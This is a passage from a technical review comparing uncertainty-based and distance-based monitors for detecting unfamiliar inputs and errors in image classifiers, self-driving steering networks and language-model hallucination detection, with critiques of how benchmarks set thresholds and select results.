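| Nearest neighbours | 0.905 | 0.928 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 77.1% |

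This comparison does include a strong supervisor, nearest neighbours applied to one ordinary network. It practically matched the ensemble on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble was better on near images and nearest neighbours were better on far ones. Xia and Bouganis had also found that ensembles did better on near images.

Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so differences of about 0.01 mean little. The low figure for Mahalanobis distance may also be partly due to the implementation. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 test three times with the same type of network and the same two near datasets, after removing some images. The average AUROC for Mahalanobis distance on near images was 0.842, up from 0.665, while the figure for nearest neighbours hardly changed, at 0.906.

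The newer version of the benchmark covers more methods on ImageNet, but its main results include neither dropout nor deep ensembles. They do show that a method that succeeds on CIFAR-10 may not succeed on ImageNet. On near ImageNet images, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.760 for plain softmax confidence. On far images, nearest neighbours did better, with 0.902 against 0.852. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far partly by how hard they had been for earlier monitors, so the lower scores on the near sets are unsurprising.

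Another test also counted altered images of known classes as acceptable, including corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected photographs. Near-image AUROC fell by more than 0.10 for most monitors, and for softmax confidence it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The drop is a fault if the monitor should reject only new classes. But the classifier got only about 54% of this mixed set right, so it would be reasonable for a monitor meant to catch errors to reject many of the altered images.

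### Thirty dropout passes on ImageNet

Instead of two groups, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, defined 11 levels of difficulty. They tested 525 ready-made ImageNet classifiers on classes from a larger version of the dataset:

1. Remove every foreign class that overlaps with a familiar one. For example, "bear" has to go because the classifier already knows "brown bear".
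2. Run the classifier on 150 images from each remaining class and average its confidence.
3. Sort the classes by this average and pick groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest to the hardest.
4. Test the monitor on 50 other images from each class.

The difficulty levels depend on the network and the score, so each monitor is tested on the classes that are hardest for it. At the hardest level, detection was close to chance. One of the hardest classes was the viceroy, a butterfly that differs from the monarch, a familiar class, by a black line across its hind wings. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

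Galil and colleagues ran dropout with 30 passes and scored each image by the entropy of the averaged outputs. This detected unfamiliar images better than plain softmax confidence, especially at the easier levels. However, the comparison changed both the number of passes and the score, which went from the highest softmax output to entropy. When they computed entropy from a single ordinary pass, most of the improvement remained. Dropout added only a little at most levels, although a few networks gained or lost a lot.

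This is a fairer test of repeated prediction than the usual comparison with softmax confidence. An engineer considering dropout can first try the entropy of a single pass, which needs no change to the network.

The study also tested ODIN, which improved detection for most networks but worsened it for others. On one large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, ODIN improved AUROC by only 0.4% at the easiest level and by 9% at the hardest. Galil and colleagues did not include deep ensembles, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would outperform ODIN.

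### Large pretrained networks

Many current image systems add a small classifier to the features of a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images. Better features can improve a supervisor without requiring repeated predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested such a classifier on DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. With either softmax confidence or the highest raw score, it detected both near and far images better than a fully supervised network of the same size. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, also reports that strong pretrained features help most with near images.

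The choice of network also changes which supervisor works best. On an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554 on near images. But according to *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025), Mahalanobis distance and its relative form are the best OpenOOD methods for vision transformers. The relative form subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, so features that are unusual for every class count less. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) found that this correction helped most with networks that had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet after pretraining.

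Supervisors can miss most unfamiliar images even on very large networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 supervisors on eight networks, using unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation set. The best combination, a relative Mahalanobis score on DINOv3 (7 billion weights), still accepted 64.4% of these images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On ResNet-50, a much smaller and older network, the best supervisor accepted 80.2%. Variants of Mahalanobis distance came first on six of the eight networks, but their lead over the next-best score was small, at 2.8 percentage points for DINOv3.

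Recent tests on large networks often leave out sampling-based uncertainty. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, compares a new distance score with 16 others on three ImageNet networks, and none of the 16 uses dropout or an ensemble. An engineer therefore has to combine evidence from separate studies, which used different networks and different sets of unfamiliar images.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) is the closest recent comparison, though it uses a small network and a kind of ensemble that needs less compute. It keeps one CIFAR-10 network fixed except for the last layer, which it varies to form the ensemble, and compares this ensemble with softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours. Every monitor uses the same features, and none has settings tuned on foreign images. Nearest neighbours had the highest AUROC. This is good evidence against varying only the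 last layer, but it may not apply to full ensembles, whose members can learn different features.

### A better monitor or a better network?

Part of an ensemble's advantage may come from its higher accuracy, not from better detection. Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of that part. Suppose that the network answers a share p of all the test inputs correctly. A perfect monitor accepts those inputs first, at no risk. At any higher coverage c, the risk is 1 − p/c. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the lowest possible risk is therefore

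1 − p + p ln p

Foreign images make up most of both tests, and every answer to them counts as wrong. Across all the test images, the fraction of correct answers, p, is about 0.09 for the single CIFAR network and 0.18 for the single ImageNet network, so even a perfect monitor would have a high average risk.

| Test | System | Accuracy on familiar images | Average risk | Lowest possible risk | Difference |
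|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | Single network | 74.4% | 0.773 | 0.697 | 0.076 |
| | Ensemble | 79.5% | 0.732 | 0.683 | 0.049 |
| ImageNet | Single network | 81.1% | 0.586 | 0.510 | 0.076 |
| | Ensemble | 84.3% | 0.570 | 0.498 | 0.072 |

On CIFAR, the ensemble reduced the average risk by 0.041. About a third of this reduction came from the extra correct answers, which lowered the best possible risk, and the rest came from a better ranking. On ImageNet, roughly three-quarters of the reduction came from the extra correct answers, and the ensemble's ranking was only slightly closer to perfect than the single network's.

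Kim and colleagues also found that the ensemble was about as confident as a single network on near images. It separated near images from familiar ones better than the single network did, mainly because it was more confident on the familiar ones.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, compared an ensemble with one larger network on CIFAR-10, using a nearest-neighbour score. One small network wrongly accepted 30.8% of foreign images, averaged over five datasets. An ensemble of three small networks accepted 27.8%, and a single network with about as many weights as the whole ensemble accepted 23.8%. This supports the earlier finding by Abe and colleagues that a larger network can match an ensemble. Abe and colleagues also found that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data depends strongly on its performance on familiar data.

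The ensemble's gain was also small on near images, where the share accepted fell from 56.8% to 53.4%. On ImageNet it was larger, from 54.0% to 46.4%. Xu and colleagues attribute the limited gains to networks trained on the same task learning similar features, even from different starting weights. Their own ensemble, which combines three networks trained on different tasks, accepted 5.6% of foreign images and 23.4% of near ones on CIFAR-10. Much of the improvement came from contrastive training, since a single network trained that way with labels accepted 11.1% and 37.4%.

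Changing the score can also help more than adding networks. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) tested one to four ImageNet networks on images of wildlife, textures and two sets of scenes. With softmax confidence as the score, one network accepted 67.0% of foreign images on average, and four accepted 63.9%. With ODIN as the score, a single network accepted 57.2%. Changing only the score leaves the classifier's predictions the same, so this improvement must come from the monitor.

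More accurate networks tend to be better at detection. Across Galil and colleagues' 525 classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.65, but among the most accurate fifth it was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the difficulty of the foreign classes. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that even differences in accuracy of more than 10 percentage points did not reliably predict which pretrained network would detect foreign images better. An engineer choosing between accurate networks therefore has to test detection separately.

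## Comparing the two in simulated driving

In a self-driving car, each steering decision changes what the camera sees next, whereas a classifier's answer to one still image has no effect on the next. A series of small errors can take the car off the road, so researchers test driving monitors by whether they raise an alarm early enough before the car fails.

The most direct comparison is *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), which compared Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles with SelfOracle's variational autoencoder and with ThirdEye, a monitor based on attention maps. The car drove in the Udacity simulator at a constant 30 miles an hour, steered by DAVE-2, a small NVIDIA network that turns each camera image into a steering angle. For dropout and ensembles, the anomaly score was the variance of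 the predicted angles.

The test contained 265 failures, in which the car left the road. They came from three groups of drives:

- **Severe weather:** 21 laps from SelfOracle's original tests, with large changes in the light as well as the weather.
- **Mild weather:** 30 laps with rain, fog or snow at ten intensities, without the changes in the light.
- **Damaged networks:** laps in sunshine, driven by networks that researchers had trained with deliberate faults, such as wrong labels or an unsuitable learning rate.

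The researchers checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. Earlier work in the same simulator had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at this speed. They used a fitted gamma distribution to set the alarm thresholds, as SelfOracle does.

### The F3 score

Grewal and colleagues rank the monitors by F3, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of failures caught:

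F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 penalizes missed failures much more heavily than false alarms. A monitor that catches every failure but has a precision of 42% scores 88 out of 100, while one that catches only 42% of failures but raises no false alarms scores 45.

This weighting makes sense if a missed failure causes a crash and a false alarm is only a brief annoyance. But it can also give a respectable score to a nearly useless monitor. If one test window in ten came before a failure, a monitor that raised an alarm in every window would score 53.

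### Results by kind of failure

The table gives F3, averaged over the three warning times.

| Monitor | Severe weather | Mild weather | Damaged networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

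Ensembles had the best average scores, and those with five networks did almost as well as those with fifty. Dropout scored about the same with 64 passes (73) as with 128 (74). The difference between dropout and the autoencoder was not statistically significant.

In severe weather, SelfOracle's autoencoder scored higher than the ensembles of 5 and 10, although Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles beat SelfOracle under all conditions. The two ensembles caught every failure and SelfOracle caught 95%, but only 42% of the ensembles' alarms were correct, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's. Grewal and colleagues also write in their summary that even fairly small ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. That was true of the ensembles of 5 and 10 on damaged networks, but not in severe weather.

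In mild weather, the ensemble of five caught 89% of failures and the autoencoder caught 84%. The main difference was again in precision, which was 91% for the ensemble and 44% for the autoencoder. On damaged networks, the autoencoder caught only 57% of failures, compared with the ensemble's 92%. The road and the weather looked normal on these drives, so the autoencoder had little unusual to detect in the images until the car had begun to drift.

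Dropout's tie with the autoencoder depends on using F3 as the metric. On average, dropout caught 92% of failures with a precision of 37%, and the autoencoder caught 79% with a precision of 60%. F1, which weights recall and precision equally, would be about 53 for dropout and 68 for the autoencoder.

Early warnings were harder for most monitors. In mild weather, the ensemble of five caught 70% of failures three seconds ahead, dropout 63% and the autoencoder 62%. On damaged networks, the ensemble caught 81%, dropout 88% and the autoencoder 41%.

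The precision figures don't give a rate of false alarms per hour. The paper defines false alarms as alarms during normal drives, but it also attributes the low precision to measuring it in anomalous conditions. An alarm in thick fog that the car happens to get through is a much more forgivable mistake than one on a clear road.

### Advantages given to the uncertainty methods

Grewal and colleagues report each monitor's results at the threshold setting that gave it the best F3 score. The target false alarm rate at that setting was 0.1% for ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. An engineer without a collection of failures could not choose the setting this way. Choosing it this way probably made little difference to the ensembles' results, which were good at every setting, but dropout did worse at the stricter settings.

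They also tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of passes, and 30 ensembles, then reported the best three of each kind. SelfOracle and ThirdEye each had one configuration, taken from earlier papers. Picking the best of many results on the test data tends to overstate a method's performance, although the small differences between ensemble sizes suggest that the effect was modest for ensembles.

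The uncertainty methods also needed newly trained driving networks, and the researchers kept only those that could drive several laps without crashing or leaving the track. They tested SelfOracle and ThirdEye with the DAVE-2 networks from the earlier studies.

### Which network was steering?

Grewal and colleagues describe their monitors as running while the car drives, but they seem to have computed the scores on recorded drives. They took the drives from the ThirdEye study, in which the original DAVE-2 network drove in bad weather and the damaged networks drove in sunshine. They computed 15.7 million uncertainty scores for 380,717 images, about 41 per image, as one would expect if they replayed the same images through many dropout settings and ensembles.

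If so, the ensemble did not measure the uncertainty of the network that was steering. In the damaged-network drives, a group of healthy networks received the camera images while a faulty network drove. The ensemble was an outside supervisor with no access to the faulty network's weights, activations or outputs.

The ensemble may have beaten the autoencoder partly because disagreement among its networks depends on the parts of the image that matter for steering, while the autoencoder's error counts every pixel equally. When a faulty network lets the car drift towards the verge, most of the image still looks ordinary, so an autoencoder can rebuild it well. Healthy steering networks, however, may disagree sharply about how to return to the lane.

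The result would then support using an ensemble to watch another driver, but it would provide little evidence about whether an ensemble can detect its own faults. If wrong labels had damaged every member in the same way, the members could agree on a bad steering angle. One advantage of replaying recordings, however, is that every monitor has to predict the same failures, which avoids the problem that Jaeger and colleagues found in comparisons between different classifiers.

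### ThirdEye and the effect of the test procedure

An attention map shows how strongly each pixel influences the network's output. In normal driving, the map tends to highlight the edges of the lane, and before a failure it may highlight the background too. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022) built *ThirdEye* on this idea. It makes 20 noisy copies of each image, computes for each copy how the steering angle would respond to a change in each pixel, and averages the resulting maps. In the version used in the comparison, the anomaly score is the change in the map's average intensity from one frame to the next.

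ThirdEye needs no retraining, but its results differed greatly between the two studies. In their original test, Stocco and colleagues reported an average F3 of 85 for this version of ThirdEye and 57 for SelfOracle. Grewal and colleagues used the same collection of drives and reported 66 for ThirdEye and 75 for SelfOracle.

The later study measured the warning windows in real seconds rather than the earlier study's fixed 15 frames, because the recordings had different frame rates. It also allowed each monitor its own threshold setting, whereas the earlier study had set every threshold for 5% false alarms. SelfOracle's precision in severe weather rose from 23% to 72%.

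One of the original figures also looks wrong. The ThirdEye study reports an F3 of 33 for SelfOracle in severe weather, but the precision of 23% and recall of 87% reported there would give an F3 of 68. Correcting this would raise SelfOracle's average from 57 to about 69, still well below ThirdEye's in that test. The choice of windows and thresholds was therefore enough to reverse the ranking of the two monitors on the same drives.

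### MarMot's rule-based checks

A lane-keeping network should steer as far left on a mirrored image as it steers right on the original. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) turned rules like this into a monitor called MarMot. If the network steers 6° to the right on the original image but only 2° to the left on the mirrored one, the anomaly score is 4. Four other checks darken the image, reduce its colour saturation, add noise or blur it, none of which should change the steering angle much. Each check needs a second pass through the network, so MarMot is not strictly a supervisor, but it needs no training of its own.

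Ayerdi and colleagues compared the checks against autoencoders, Monte Carlo dropout with 16 passes and an ensemble of ten networks. They used many of the same Udacity recordings as Grewal and colleagues, including the ones with mild weather but only one drive with a day-night cycle. They set each threshold 10% above the highest score from reference recordings of normal driving.

| Monitor | Weather: failures caught | Weather: AUROC | Damaged networks: failures caught | Damaged networks: AUROC | False alarm rate |
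|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 100% | 0.900 | 79% | 0.884 | 17% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 26% | 0.732 | 22% | 0.419 | 0% |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 17% | 0.517 | 46% | 0.608 | 20% |
| Mirror check | 54% | 0.753 | 43% | 0.544 | 20% |
| Saturation check | 17% | 0.522 | 88% | 0.938 | 20% |

The autoencoder did better than the ensemble here, whereas Grewal and colleagues found the reverse overall. The threshold can't be the only reason for the difference, because the autoencoder also had the higher AUROC in both groups.

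The two studies tested different kinds of ensemble on damaged networks. Ayerdi and colleagues trained ten networks with the same fault as the one that was driving, and used them as the ensemble that monitored it. This ensemble performed badly, as one would expect if the fault made its members agree on the wrong answer or disagree all the time.

This does not explain the weather results, for which both studies used healthy networks. A likelier cause is that Ayerdi and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if it came at any point in the stretch of driving before a failure, which lasted at least 100 frames. Each drive had bad weather from the start. An autoencoder that raised an alarm whenever there was fog could therefore get credit for predicting every failure in fog, even if the alarm was unrelated to when the car left the road.

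The false alarm rates are also weak evidence. They come from only ten stretches of normal driving, so a single false alarm adds 10 percentage points. The stretches come from the recording used to train the networks, where both autoencoders and ensembles should perform best.

### A small robot on a taped track

Ayerdi and colleagues repeated the comparison on a LeoRover, a four-wheeled robot that followed a road marked with coloured tape at up to 0.4 metres a second. The failures came from filters applied to the camera images, changes to the track, such as an obstacle or a covered line, and damaged networks. The table gives the share of failures caught on each of two circuits.

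| Monitor | Image filters | Changes to the track | Damaged networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror check | 35%, 65% | 44%, 56% | 100%, 100% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 31%, 37% | 11%, 11% | 53%, 33% |
| Dropout, 16 passes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 33% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 17%, 27% | 18%, 11% | 12%, 9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |

The variational autoencoder had caught every weather failure in the simulator, but on the robot it caught at most a tenth of the failures of any kind. The convolutional autoencoder did best of the four on the robot, although it had done worst in SelfOracle's original simulator tests. Ayerdi and colleagues suggest that real camera images affect the autoencoders differently. They also point out that the anomalies on the robot began suddenly, while those in the simulator lasted for the whole drive.

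The ensemble beat both autoencoders on filters and damaged networks, but not on changes to the track. Each circuit had only nine recordings of track changes, so the ensemble's 11% is a single failure.

The mirror check scored high, but it also raised alarms during milder anomalies that the robot drove through without leaving the track. On one circuit, it raised an alarm in 50% of the drives with mild filters and 53% of those with mildly damaged networks. The ensemble raised no alarms in the drives with mild filters, but it raised one in 43% of those with damaged networks. Dropout raised no alarms in any of these drives, though it had also missed most of the real failures.

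### Newer simulators and physical cars

More recent studies use driving systems closer to current practice, but they generally address different questions. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested *SRP*, a supervisor that uses a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car's own motion and the map. They ran three modern driving networks on 220 routes in CARLA, a simulator with city traffic. Unlike SelfOracle, SRP learns from recorded failures of the network it monitors. The researchers compared it with monitors based on the networks' plans and predictions, but not with an autoencoder or an ensemble.

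SRP had the highest AUROC for all three networks. On one of them, DriveTransformer, it reached 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that tracks how consistent the car's recent plans and controls are. When Liang and colleagues chose thresholds on the test routes to allow 5% false alarms, SRP also gave more warning, averaging 0.70 seconds against 0.63 (counting missed failures as zero). When they fixed the thresholds in advance on separate routes, the consistency monitor caught 60% of failures, compared with 44% for SRP, and gave more warning. SRP kept its lead on the other two networks. The reversal on DriveTransformer is a good reason to distrust rankings like Grewal and colleagues', which rely on settings chosen after seeing the failures.

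*EvoEye* (2026) monitors signals passed between the modules of Apollo, a complete driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. With a target false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, its monitor caught a higher share of dangerous frames than the strongest alternative, by 15 percentage points in one CARLA scenario and 24 in another. EvoEye repeatedly collects new simulated drives in areas where its monitor makes mistakes and trains the monitor on them.

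The most relevant physical test comes from *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drove a small DonkeyCar racing car with four problems: darkness, blur, biased steering and delayed processing. The last two do not start in the image, so the researchers expected an autoencoder's error to miss them. It captured most of them, because a steering fault soon moved the car to places where the camera images were unfamiliar. A second score, based partly on Monte Carlo dropout, helped to detect steering and control faults but added little to the accuracy of the car's confidence estimates.

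This result fits the autoencoder's good score on damaged networks in MarMot's simulator test, but not its poor score in Grewal and colleagues' test. Timing may explain the difference. In one of ThirdEye's recorded failures, a faulty network missed a bend, and SelfOracle's error rose above the threshold only after the car had left the road. An autoencoder can detect a steering fault through its effects and still be too late to prevent the failure. Mao and colleagues measured how well confidence matched the true chance of staying safe, which does not show whether an alarm would have come in time.

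### From the simulator to the road

In a simulator, researchers can stage hundreds of failures without hurting anyone and record exactly when each one begins. They can also repeat the same fog at ten intensities, which they can't do on a real road. This makes simulator tests a good way to find out what a monitor misses. For example, Grewal and colleagues found that the autoencoder was weak on damaged networks, and engineers can act on that warning.

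False alarms on real roads are much harder to predict from these tests. The normal driving in Grewal and colleagues' test was one sunny lap for each of the three groups of drives. Real roads also have low sun, tunnels, roadworks and wet patches, which a car must handle without raising an alarm each time. If false alarms occur independently, an engineer would need about 300 hours of normal driving without one to show with 95% confidence that they happen less than once in 100 hours.

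The 265 failures are also weaker evidence than 265 independent failures would be, because they came from about 70 laps, and failures on the same lap share the same weather and driving network. All the drives tested one network design, DAVE-2, on one task, keeping to a lane, so a monitor that recognises when DAVE-2 is about to leave the road might not notice that another system has overlooked a cyclist.

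Replayed drives cannot show whether an alarm would have prevented the failure, because if the car had braked three seconds earlier, every later camera image would have been different. Testing the fallback requires running the monitor in the loop, as DeepGuard did.

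## Comparing the two on language models and robot policies

Few developers can afford to train a large language model or robot policy five times to make a deep ensemble. But a single model can give different predictions for the same input, because it generates its outputs partly at random. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a softmax distribution over its vocabulary, so it can give a different answer when asked the same question again. Some robot policies turn random noise into movements, so new noise gives a new movement.

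All of these samples come from one set of weights, so their spread reflects the width of the model's own output distribution rather than disagreement between separately trained networks. It therefore also rises when a question has several good answers. For example, a model may give ten different correct answers to "Name a river in France".

### Semantic entropy

Text raises another difficulty, because two answers can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring the spread over meanings. The team included Yarin Gal, who had helped to develop Monte Carlo dropout. Their method works as follows:

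1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in one group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A language model can judge this.
3. Find the share p(c) of the answers in each group c.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

Suppose that a model gives these five answers when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets.

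| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | G12C |
| Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS. | G12C |
| It acts on KRAS with the G12C mutation. | G12C |
| KRAS G12D | G12D |
| The target is KRAS G12D. | G12D |

The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673. If every wording counted as a separate answer, the entropy would be ln 5 = 1.609, the same as for five different wordings of the correct answer, G12C. With answers grouped by meaning, five answers of G12C score 0, but so do five answers of G12D, which is wrong.

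This version counts answers, while the standard version weights them by the probabilities the model assigned. Farquhar and colleagues found little difference between the two. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's activations averaged 0.687.

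Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. In one example, the model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, and the method treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer. Long texts need extra steps because two biographies of one person may mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions.

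### Scores from a single answer

The cheapest alternative uses the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote. For n tokens with probabilities p_1, …, p_n, the perplexity is

exp(−[ln p_1 + … + ln p_n] / n)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give a perplexity of 1.67, and higher values are more suspect. A token can have a low probability because the model is uncertain about the facts or merely because the wording is unusual.

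A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the activations it computes for each token. The simplest kind computes σ(wᵀh + b), where h is the hidden state and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. An engineer fits w and b to answers already labelled right or wrong. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe therefore needs examples of mistakes.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors of hallucinations, which are fluent but false or unsupported outputs, on 17 datasets that included trivia, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors on four language models. SelfCheckGPT compares the main answer with the other sampled answers, and self-evaluation asks the model whether its own answer is true.

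| Detector | Extra answers sampled | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore version) | 5 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | 0 (one extra query) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

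The probe scored best of the five on every model, and perplexity, which needs no sampling, beat semantic entropy on all four. But the probe had an advantage, because the researchers trained it on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. They also used the test data to decide whether a high or a low score counted as suspect, a choice an engineer has to make beforehand. None of their AUROCs is below 0.5, so a detector that ranked answers backwards, with a true AUROC of 0.40, would apparently appear in the results as 0.60.

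Semantic entropy did much better in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). On TriviaQA questions, it scored 0.884 with Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 0.723 and 0.813 for two probes and 0.664 for the likelihood of the answer. For the same model and questions, *OpenHalDet* reports 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.83 for both the probe and perplexity. Test details can evidently reverse the ranking, so neither result can be relied on for a different system.

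Probes have a clearer advantage on long answers, where one paragraph may mix true and false statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. The labels came from a larger language model with web search. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

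| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy did about as well as the linear probe on mathematics (0.852 against 0.845), and the entropy of single tokens did better than the probe on trivia.

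At a 10% false alarm rate on long factual answers, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented details in the 70B model's answers, and semantic entropy caught 39%. A stronger probe that also adjusts some of the model's weights caught 72%, but it changes the model it monitors, so it can't simply be added to a finished network. Obeso and colleagues consider even the stronger probe too unreliable for practical use. Their labels were also imperfect, since the labelling system found 81% of the errors they planted in Wikipedia passages and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

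### Probes on unfamiliar topics

Probes can themselves fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside their training data. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the trained classifier did worse when its training questions came from another dataset.

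Obeso and colleagues had more encouraging results, with probes that worked on mathematics and medical prompts even though their training data contained no mathematics and none of those medical prompts. The most likely reason is the breadth of the training data, which included about 25,000 answers from five models on subjects ranging from biology to court cases. The format of the answers also mattered. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. On short answers, probes trained on long ones scored less than 0.05 lower than those trained on short ones.

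A change of language can also make inputs unfamiliar. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on the internal signals of six models in English or Arabic and tested them in the other language. Performance always fell, by amounts that depended on the model and the direction of transfer. They rescaled the test language's features using the test set itself, so the method requires a batch of answers in the new language, but not labels for them.

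A simpler score may generalize better. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a score based on the model's confidence beat a probe on new domains. The paper's explanation is that a hidden state of 4,096 numbers contains many features that the probe was not trained on, whereas a confidence score reduces them to one familiar quantity.

### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

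Distance-based supervisors, such as Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, can also use a language model's hidden states. Deciding what counts as familiar is difficult because a general language model's training data cover most subjects and its developer may not release them. An engineer would normally choose a narrower reference set, such as questions that a bank's customer service system should handle.

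The resulting score shows whether a question is outside that set, which helps the system refuse requests it was never meant to answer. As with images, the score does not show whether the answer is right. For example, a popular misconception is wrong but familiar, because the training text repeats it.

None of the 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* measures distance from familiar data, so its results don't show how well distance-based detection works on text. The closest comparison concerns world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), the variance between repeated predictions had an AUROC of 0.873 for detecting cases where the model ignored the action, compared with 0.814 for nearest-neighbour distance. For detecting predictions that diverged from what really happened, the figures were 0.934 and 0.731.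 The labels marked bad predictions, not unfamiliar scenes, so the task favoured a score based on the model's own uncertainty.

### The same falsehood in every sample

Five wrong answers of G12D get a semantic entropy of 0, the same as five correct answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They sampled 15 answers to each question and separated the errors that appeared in every sample from those that varied. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

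| Monitor | Errors that vary | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus one on another model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fell below chance because some correct answers vary between samples, so a repeated error scores as more trustworthy than the average correct answer. This result follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors. The drop for probes is more informative because the selection does not force it. It suggests that the hidden states also distinguish a repeated error from a correct answer less clearly.

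Larger models made fewer errors that varied across samples, but repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Repeated errors matter more on some tasks than others. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), all the samples shared one meaning for 39% of the hallucinated answers to ambiguous questions and for 99% of those in financial summaries. Token probabilities were often still somewhat informative in these cases, but across the seven datasets, between 21% and 56% of these errors had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer with a single meaning.

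Probes also outperform semantic entropy on common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples.

Many recent language models can write out their reasoning before answering, and this makes their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this mode on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. The study sampled eight answers to each question and computed the share of pairs of wrong answers that matched. If three of four wrong answers are identical, 3 of the 6 pairs match, so the share is 0.5. Reasoning raised the average share in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems.

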